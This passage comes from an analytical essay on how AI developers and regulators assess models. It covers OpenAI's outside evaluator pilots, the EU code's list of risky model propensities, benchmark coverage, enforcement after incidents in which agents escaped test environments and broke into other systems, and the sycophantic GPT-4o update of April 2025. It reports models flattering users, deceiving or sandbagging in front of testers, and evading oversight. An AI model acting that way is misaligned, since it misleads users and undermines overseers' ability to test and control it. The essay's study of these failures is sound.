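| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the model's internal computations | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

Every assessor on this list will study how models behave or how they compute, so these assessors will not look only at controls. Transluce will also study whether the developer's tests measure what they should (construct validity).

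However, the scopes are narrower than the topics suggest. In October, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence: training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers; strong tests suggest that it has no propensity to do so; it never tried during internal use; and the developer would detect any reasoning about it. In the terms for the pilot, the second claim has become that strong tests "do not elicit subversion". An assessor can establish this by running the tests, but to establish the October version, the assessor would also have to show that the tests are good predictors of the model's behaviour in untested situations. The new wording better reflects what an assessor can achieve in four months, but it describes test results rather than the model's disposition.

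Apollo Research will need ordinary records for most of this. OpenAI has agreed to provide training data, records of changes made during training, monitoring systems and examples of behaviour the monitors flagged. Here the records complement the study of dispositions, because without logs of a model's internal use, nobody could show that it never attempted subversion during that use.

An assessor with good access can also test whether a control works. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI recently worked with METR to stress-test its monitors, and the two have provisionally agreed on another such assessment. An assessor who checked only whether OpenAI had a monitoring system would mark it as present regardless of how the monitors performed in the stress test.

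### The limits on access and publication

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Its staff will be able to use a handful of models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI, and read raw chains of thought, selected internal tests and many transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves each staff member. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs.

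Transluce controls what its report says, subject to two restrictions. OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. The second restriction seems more serious, because Apollo Research expects some of the worst risks to come from internal use before release. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside OpenAI's management will see them. Transluce will also publish which access requests OpenAI granted or refused, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

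Apollo Research has similar rights to explain its limits, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, the team may report the refusal.

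Critics focus on the assessors' conversations with OpenAI staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the Apollo Research team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that staff interviews help evaluators find their blind spots, and that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

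By early December the dispute had sharpened. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo Research, as saying that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo Research's reports and Transluce's report are still to come, so it is too early to say what the pilots will reveal about any model. Mowshowitz seems right that OpenAI has let credible people investigate important questions when nobody forced it to, but has not done what Altman promised.

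These restrictions push evaluators towards checkable controls for a reason that the usual account of the streetlight effect leaves out. Evaluators want to study dispositions and have some methods for doing so, but the developer controls which models, records and people they can reach. A developer might limit access to protect trade secrets, keep its systems secure or avoid embarrassment, and an outsider usually can't tell which. Better tests would not solve this problem, but a legal right of access for evaluators might.

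### Competition for staff and money

There seems to be no data on whether certification takes staff or money away from deeper audits, so the argument that it does rests on guesses about how similar the two kinds of work are.

A certification auditor needs to know how to read procedures, sample records and interview managers, while the teams at OpenAI need people who can train, test and take apart large models. Few people could easily move between the two jobs. METR has staff at Anthropic and two assessments planned at OpenAI, so deep audits may compete for specialists with each other far more than with certification. Brundage and colleagues treat the supply of good auditors as one of the main obstacles to their plan.

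Certification could compete with deeper evaluation for money, since a company's board may have a single budget for outside assurance, and a certificate is the cheaper way to have something to show customers. So far, the sums promised for deeper evaluation are growing. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the company and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture's specialist AI business will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. These investments are still only planned, and it is unclear how much of the money will go to studying dispositions.

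Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluations, just as companies pay for their own certificates. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator who depends on the developer's fees has a reason to prefer findings that cause no trouble, and it is easier to be lenient about a disposition, where the evidence is open to interpretation, than about a missing log. METR and Transluce avoid this problem by refusing payment, but they are small. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if developers give their findings little weight when deciding what to build.

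## The EU code that names model propensities

Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI study what those companies let them study. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. The code of practice that explains this requirement lists ten tendencies that could make a model dangerous, including deceiving, ignoring the law and seeking power. The code is the strongest legal counterexample to the charge that regulators ask only for what they can easily check.

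### Article 55 and the code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Article 55 covers those with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely enough to harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

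The developer of such a model must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack. Protecting the model is a matter of controls, but a developer can't evaluate a model or explain an incident without looking at what the model does.

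The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, lists the tendencies to look for, which Article 55 does not. Signing the Code is voluntary and does not conclusively prove that a developer complies with the Act. The Code also matters to developers that don't sign it, because the Commission expects companies that follow no approved code to show how their own measures meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, as Chan (2026) explains in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a brief from the research organisation GovAI.

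The Code names these propensities as possible sources of systemic risk:

1. misalignment with what humans intend
2. misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights
3. using capabilities in harmful ways, for example to manipulate or deceive
4. "hallucinating", producing misinformation or obscuring where information came from
5. discriminatory bias
6. unreliable performance
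7. lawlessness, meaning too little regard for legal duties or for other people's legally protected interests
8. "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to having its goals changed, or power-seeking
9. colluding with other AI systems
10. failing to coordinate with other AI systems, or coming into conflict with them

A refund agent that lies about the return period would show at least the third. Developers must consider the whole list when they identify risks, and they must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Several of the possible causes that the Code lists, including deception and power-seeking, are dispositions.

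The Code is less demanding when a developer decides whether to release a model. The developer must define measurable levels of risk in advance. For the four risks above, it must define them by capability and may add propensities. A developer could set a limit on how well its model can hack but none on how readily it does so. Starting with capability is sensible, because a model that cannot carry out a cyberattack won't do so whatever its propensities. The developer must also consider everything its risk analysis found, including any harmful propensities. But it can more easily explain away a worrying result if it never said beforehand what result would stop the release.

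### What the Code asks of a test

The Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations of a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Affordances are what the model's surroundings let it do, such as using tools. The "and/or" gives developers some room to concentrate on capabilities, but they must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which a fixed list of questions would miss.

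Testers also have to use good elicitation, meaning technical work to bring out the full range of a model's behaviour, such as giving it better tools, more computing time or extra training. This work must match the skill of people who might misuse the model and the conditions in which customers will probably use it.

Elicitation suits capabilities better than propensities. If engineers give a model extra training and it then writes working attack code, they learn what a determined attacker could get from it. If they train the refund agent to mislead customers and it does, they learn only that it can lie, not whether it would have lied in the shop without that training. To find that out, they need a test that closely resembles the shop.

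Developers must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, which the Code defines to include detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming. The Code suggests inspecting full transcripts, using reasoning traces that represent what goes on inside the model, and measuring or reducing the model's ability to evade oversight. These are more aims than proven methods, and a developer can try all of them without knowing whether they worked.

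The results must also have "external validity", meaning they are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A developer may support this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world and the variety of conditions it covers. This documentation helps a reader judge the test, but it doesn't solve Santos-Grueiro's identification problem.

The rules on staff and time are easier to check. Testers might qualify through a PhD or three years of relevant work, and the Code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. Testers should get whatever access the test requires, which can include the model's internal activations, its chains of thought and a version of it with few safety restrictions.

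### When a developer can do without outside evaluators

In addition to running their own tests, developers must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, unless one of two exemptions applies. These evaluators must not depend financially on the developer, but the Code does not specify how large a fee would make them dependent.

A developer that searches early for suitable evaluators and finds none may go ahead without them. A public call open for 20 business days would count as such a search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Since few organisations can do this work, the exemption may apply fairly often, especially to the risks that are hardest to test.

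The developer can also skip outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it already knows well. For a given risk, the new model must score no higher than the old one on light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for harm to occur. Finally, there must be no known difference between the models, including in their propensities, that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

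This makes sense for a small update, and it saves scarce evaluators for models that need them more. But it can miss changes in a model's dispositions. Suppose new training leaves a model's benchmark scores unchanged but makes it more willing to deceive. If the developer hasn't noticed the change, there is no known difference, and the developer need not involve the outside evaluators who might have discovered it. The developer must allow a wide safety margin for measurement errors, but that margin does little to protect against a tendency nobody measured.

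Once a model is released, the Code gives outside evaluators stronger rights than some of OpenAI's assessors have. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, its chains of thought where available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The same "similarly safe" exemption applies to this access requirement. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and in normal circumstances may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

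### How a propensity becomes a document

A developer that has signed the Code sends a Model Report to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time it releases a model. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let officials read what the model did. But if a model misbehaves in one test conversation out of 20, five random samples have only a 23% chance of including an example (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23). Officials would need 59 samples to have a 95% chance. They can ask for more, and the developer must include any transcript that matters to understanding the risk.

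Measure 7.1 also requires the report to describe the model's propensities and to include a specification of how the developer intends the model to behave. The specification covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt, which is the text a model receives before a user's conversation begins.

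Chan proposes four criteria for judging these specifications:

| Criterion | Example |
|---|---|
| It includes every intended behaviour that significantly affects systemic risk | Limits on how far the model may act on its own |
| Its principles are detailed enough to show their effect on risk | Whether a ban on helping to build weapons also covers general facts about them |
| It explains how the model should handle significant conflicts | Honesty against withholding dangerous information |
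| It includes the system prompts for all the developer's own products that use the model | The website, the phone app and the interface for programmers |

The Code doesn't contain this rubric. Chan derives it from the requirement's apparent purpose, which is to help the AI Office judge whether a developer's safeguards fit the risks. That purpose is also why the rubric covers only significant conflicts. OpenAI's published specification has more than 30 principles, and even 30 would form 435 pairs (30 × 29 ÷ 2). Chan puts the number of potential conflicts above 800, which seems to count each pair twice, but either figure is too many to write up one by one.

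An official could use the rubric to catch a careless developer. If a company tests its model for flattery but its specification never mentions flattery, the official can ask why. An earlier version of the specification for Anthropic's Claude, for example, had no principles about autonomy. The rubric also suggests comparing the submitted system prompts with ones that outsiders have extracted from the products. But the criteria only concern the developer's description of the model, and a model could behave differently from a specification that met all four.

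The specification would also leave out some of what shapes a model's behaviour in use. Chan thinks the Code probably doesn't require developers to report the prompts that other businesses write, because developers cannot foresee them. The report would therefore omit the online shop's instructions to its refund agent, even though they might be the reason the agent closes cases quickly.

Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) explain in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* why system prompts are weak evidence of behaviour. They discuss proposals for a US regulator, but their argument applies equally to the EU. Auditors like system prompts because they can read them, but an instruction's effect can vary with its wording, its formatting, the length of the conversation and the model. An official also interprets "be truthful" through a lifetime of social understanding,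 while the model responds to patterns from its training.

They warn that a regulator who relies on prompts may certify a developer's intentions instead of the model's performance. A company could even write a prompt to please the regulator, then train the model further to behave differently. They still want companies to keep their prompts and record who changed them, when and why. In 2025 an unauthorised change to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to make false claims about a "white genocide". A record of such a change helps investigators find the cause, even though reading the prompt beforehand would not have reliably predicted the result.

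The Code avoids the worst of this problem because the specification comes with test results. The specification also gives evaluators a baseline, since they can't tell whether a model has departed from its intended behaviour without knowing what its developer intended. But busy officials may read the specification closely and skim the test results. *Tech Policy Press' The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* suggests that every Model Report include a standard summary of which version the evaluators tested, what access they had, how they elicited the behaviour and which statistical tests they used. This would make thin evaluations easier to spot.

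Official guidance is easier to write for the organisational duties. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on who in a company should be responsible for systemic risk, with a detailed checklist. Clear responsibility is valuable, especially when a test finds a problem. But an assessor could work through much of such a checklist using an organisation chart and meeting minutes, and a comparable checklist for judging a test of power-seeking would be far harder to write.

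### What six well-known benchmarks measure

Developers need tests for the propensities on the Code's list. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi et al., 2025) examined whether public benchmarks provide them, using 194,955 questions from six benchmarks that developers often cite when they release models. More than half of the questions came from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, and 30% came from BBQ, which tests for social bias.

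Experts labelled 597 of the questions by hand, recording which of the Code's capabilities and propensities each one tested. The researchers then had three AI models label the same questions, and used the one that agreed most closely with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

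The shares below are averages across the six benchmarks, so that MMLU does not dominate the results. They add up to more than 100% because a question can test several things. The study used nine propensities, merging the first two on the Code's list.

| What the questions test | Kind | Questions | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Propensity | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | Propensity | 36,258 | 31.2% |
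| Discriminatory bias | Propensity | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Misalignment with human intent | Propensity | 813 | 0.2% |
| Goal-pursuing or power-seeking | Propensity | 15 | 0.1% |
| Collusion or conflict with other AI | Propensity | 0 | 0% |
| Operating autonomously | Capability | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | Capability | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | Capability | 0 | 0% |
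| Automating AI research | Capability | 0 | 0% |

The benchmarks cover propensities far more than capabilities, but nearly all of that coverage goes to three propensities that a tester can examine with a written question and an answer key. To see whether a model colludes or evades oversight, a tester has to build a setting in which it could. The lists of capabilities and propensities each include some items that are easy to test and some that are hard, so the results don't fit a simple contrast between well-studied controls and neglected dispositions.

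Even for the propensities with the most questions, many of the questions don't measure the propensity itself. About 88,600 of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where Prandi and colleagues count a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. But a model may answer wrongly because it doesn't know the answer, which is different from a tendency to make things up. TruthfulQA, which was designed to provoke false statements, supplies only 738 questions. Most of the misalignment questions are exam questions about ethical theory, which a model can answer correctly without behaving well. Apart from these, only 31 questions in the whole collection bear on loss of control.

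Some of the labels look doubtful. Gemini marked about 1,850 of the 2,500 questions in HLE, a set of very difficult expert questions, as tests of whether a model uses its capabilities harmfully. A labelling error seems a more likely explanation than the one Prandi and colleagues give, which is that HLE is forward-looking. The experts had labelled only 30 HLE questions, so they might not have noticed such an error. The zeros are more believable, because none of these benchmarks was built to test how an AI agent acts over a long task.

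The choice of benchmarks matters more, because the study left out the specialised and often confidential evaluations by organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, where a developer would look for evidence about loss of control. The study therefore shows that a developer cannot meet the Code with popular benchmarks alone, but it leaves open whether anyone runs the missing tests. Newer tests have also begun to fill some gaps. *AI Models Flout EU Law in Up to 93% of Tested Scenarios* (Willing, 2026) describes one from the Dutch non-profit Aithos that gives AI agents realistic tasks and checks whether they obey EU law. It measures something close to what the Code calls "lawlessness".

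Prandi and colleagues write that the popular topics crowd out the others, but a count of questions can't show this. If somebody adds 50,000 questions about bias to a collection, the share about power-seeking falls even if every test of it remains. Prandi and colleagues also blame convenience and the field's early concern with bias and misinformation, which is plausible, but they didn't ask the people who built the benchmarks. MMLU was built to measure knowledge, and developers later found other uses for the scores.

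### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, require access to models, evaluate them itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a spokesman said in September (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A regulation in force since 10 August sets out how developers must provide access for evaluations and how the Commission appoints independent experts (Future of Life Institute, 2026, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). In principle, the Office could use these powers to study a model's dispositions directly.

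Its evaluation unit has only 36 people for this work. METR needed about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to answer one question about one company. At that rate, the unit could run perhaps 14 such projects at a time if it did nothing else. That is far more capacity than New York's enforcers had, but the unit has to cover several developers, many models and four required risks.

On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the topics in Euractiv's article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and gave more detail in October.

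By then the Commission was also looking into incidents from the summer, in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists the Commission's later questions about the incidents. The requests can be sorted by the kind of evidence they seek:

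| What the Commission asked about | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| **First requests, August** | |
| Copyright compliance and summaries of training data | Documents |
| How developers respond to outside safety advice | Documents |
| Protection against theft of the model, by people or by AI | Controls |
| Whether models run in environments they cannot escape | Controls |
| How much access outside evaluators get | Controls, though the evaluators may study behaviour |
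| How developers monitor use after release | Controls, though the monitoring records behaviour |
| **Later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic** | |
| How many incidents occurred, and where they affected the EU | Behaviour |
| How the companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices | Documents and controls |
| Reports that newer models are harder to monitor | Behaviour, and whether a control still works |

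None of the August topics Virkkunen described was directly about what a model tends to do. This supports the claim that assessors favour documents and controls, even under a code that names propensities. It is weaker evidence that they do so because controls are easy to check. Agents had just escaped from test environments, so the regulator had good reason to ask about those environments. Companies that signed the Code must also send the Office their evaluation results when they release a model, so officials may have seen no need to request them again.

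The later questions come closer to behaviour, because the incidents had shown some of it. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page records a special meeting of the EU's independent experts on 9 October, which covered the incidents and how far anyone can monitor such models. The Commission can learn from a count of incidents what models have done, but not what they would do in other circumstances. Monitoring matters for both kinds of safety, because if people can no longer follow a model's reasoning, they lose both a control and a way to study its dispositions.

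In an open letter described by Uuk, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power, and to use its stronger powers if necessary. In early December, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

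The investigations would also have to settle whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption applies because the incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code supports this view because it calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including before release, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office may find it hardest to investigate a model while its developer is still shaping its dispositions.

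## The GPT-4o release of April 2025

Outsiders seldom learn what a developer knew about a model's disposition when it decided to release the model. In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. It then gave an unusually full account of its decision to release the update. The updated model was sycophantic: it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of the truth or of their own interests. When one user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, it replied that the idea had potential. In more serious conversations, it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

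OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The company published a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the software blogger Willison (2025) compared to a good postmortem of an outage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Their account differs from OpenAI's on one important point.

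### A reward for pleasing users

To train an update, OpenAI fine-tunes a base model on examples of ideal responses, then has the model write its own responses and scores them with several reward signals. Training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published specification, and whether users like it.

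The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changes to the model's memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback counts a quarter as much as the main signal, the honest answer has the higher total, 0.925 to 0.825. If feedback counts three-quarters as much, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.275 to 1.175, even though the honest answer still scores higher on the main signal.

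Other developers' training has similar effects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models at different stages of training. Base models seldom dropped a stated answer just because the user objected, but every model with later training did so.

### The checks before the launch

OpenAI made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety. It then ran A/B tests on a small number of users, giving different users different versions and comparing the results. A version that staff called HH won.

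| Check | What it measured | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
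| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked to it at length | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |

None of these checks specifically tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's specification listed it as a behavior to avoid and staff had discussed the risk. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so such a check was feasible. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the release process. It did test for hallucination and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to stop a launch.

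The two accounts differ over what the expert testers said. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal test results. The difference matters because managers can dismiss vague unease more easily than a named fault that the company's own rules prohibit.

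### Why the user trials prevailed

OpenAI's update had good test results, but some experts had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI launched it because the trial users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

The decision to release the update was more defensible than it now looks. Expert testers' impressions can be wrong, and this case is famous because they were right. To judge how much weight their unease deserved, one would need to know how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine.

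But the user trials were poor evidence on this question. OpenAI had used thumbs-up clicks both to train the model and to judge it, so a model that had learned to win clicks by flattery would do well both times. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,405 people that Stanford researchers published in *Science* in March 2026. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or make up after a conflict. They also trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again. OpenAI should therefore have expected preference and return visits to rise with a more sycophantic model, as well as with a better one.

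Trials of this kind also hide harm to a small minority. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, and the preferences of the other 9,993 would decide the result.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to trust the A/B tests. By April 2025 the team running ChatGPT treated the share of users who came back each day or week as an important measure of success. The test results were easy to measure, but they were also good news for the business. This makes the case weaker evidence that assessors prefer some kinds of evidence because they can check them. A company that cared mainly about growth might have launched HH even if it had an excellent test for sycophancy.

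### The withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost immediately. By Sunday the company had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The ability to restore an earlier version is a checkable control, and OpenAI used it to end the release within days, before it fully understood why the model flattered people. But it could only return users to an existing version, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored one, released in late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI kept the March version because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding, so it again put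 measured performance ahead of a known problem with the model's disposition.

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases support the claim that dispositions matter for safety, but they can't be attributed to HH, which was in general use for only a few days. A crisis during a conversation also doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. Controls failed in some of these conversations too, and OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

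### How well the case fits the streetlight charge

The GPT-4o release is the most direct example in AI of how measurable evidence can outweigh evidence about a disposition. OpenAI's decision-makers had both test scores and expert impressions of the same model. The two conflicted, and the company later explained why it followed the scores. With New York's audits or the AI Act, one has to infer from documents why people settled for the evidence they did.

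The case is still an imperfect fit. OpenAI did study the model's disposition, by having experienced staff spend a lot of time talking to it, and no regulator or auditor had asked for the A/B tests. The evidence OpenAI favoured concerned the model's behaviour and users' reactions to it, so the company was not choosing a stop button or a log over the study of dispositions. The mistake was in how managers weighed the testers' findings. Nothing suggests that the A/B tests had taken time or money away from the testers, so the release is not evidence of crowding out.

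Other parts of OpenAI's work at the time look more like neglect of what was hard to see. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how ChatGPT affected users' emotional well-being, surveying more than 4,000 users and following 981 people for a month. One researcher described the work as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find". The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because lonely or troubled people use it more.

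### The promise to block launches

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on testers' impressions or rough proxy measures, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give hands-on testing more weight.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of conversations resembling real use, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early trials with real users, the fast model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

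This is a large improvement, and the results from real conversations make it more convincing. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same kind of grader produced both the training score and the test results, the model may have learned to avoid only the flattery that this grader detects. Training on thumbs-up clicks had caused a similar problem, although a sycophancy score is a much better target than a popularity score.

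The commercial pressure remained. Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they had lost a friend. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, OpenAI also updated the default model after consulting more than 170 mental health experts, and reported that the update cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%.

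An August 2026 release of new default models for ChatGPT tested the promise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) card reports that the share of acceptable responses in simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Failures therefore tripled, on a test that OpenAI had deliberately made difficult. Experiments with real users showed no increase in bad responses. OpenAI released the model and promised to monitor it and investigate the discrepancy.

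As in April 2025, OpenAI let reassuring results from users outweigh a warning sign. This time it had counted undesirable responses, which is much better evidence than asking whether people liked the model. OpenAI's promise did not specify how bad a result must be to block a launch, so whether the company kept it depends on where one sets that threshold.

The GPT-5.6 card lists no separate sycophancy test. The safety, health and alignment sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover deception and emotional reliance but give no sycophancy score either. The Astra card does describe a new alignment evaluation that a model must pass before OpenAI's staff can use it. OpenAI has therefore extended the principle that bad behaviour can block a model to internal use, but anyone who wants to know whether its latest models flatter people must rely mainly on outside tests.

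### Sycophancy tests in late 2026

One outside test is the benchmark in *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, September 2026). A simulated user pressed a model over five messages, for instance by demanding that it take their side against a colleague who missed a deadline. An AI judge then scored the whole conversation for whether the model stuck to the evidence and, separately, for whether it acknowledged the user's feelings appropriately.

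Of the benchmark's 500 scenarios, 390 test for sycophancy and 110 test how a model responds to feelings. The researchers tested eight widely used models, which tended to give in to the user under sustained pressure. When told to put accuracy first, the models over-corrected and became cold or dismissive. The results don't show how often either happens in ordinary use, because the researchers built the scenarios to provoke failure. They wrote two versions of each, and if another model failed on only one, they kept that one.

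A test that scored only sycophancy would miss the coldness and record an improvement. Some earlier benchmarks would even have rewarded the coldness, because they count sympathy for a user as sycophancy.

Turning sycophancy into a metric therefore seems to have reduced the problem and shifted part of it to defining the metric. OpenAI's scores improved greatly once it measured sycophancy and trained against it. But developers now have to decide how much warmth is too much, and researchers disagree about what to count, which is a problem of construct validity. The title of an expert survey by Ye and colleagues, cited in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), calls sycophancy a "fragmented construct". The wider trend is also less encouraging than OpenAI's figures. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports on a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language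 models, which found that nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had got worse, including the tendency to agree with the user.

Even a good score may not apply to the product people use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares four leading models on the same 1,000 prompts, sent once through the ordinary chat app and once through the API. The amount of sycophancy differed between the two. An assessor who tests a model through the API, because it is easier to run thousands of prompts that way, could therefore misjudge how sycophantic the chatbot is for most users.

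## Experiments in auditing what a model tends to do

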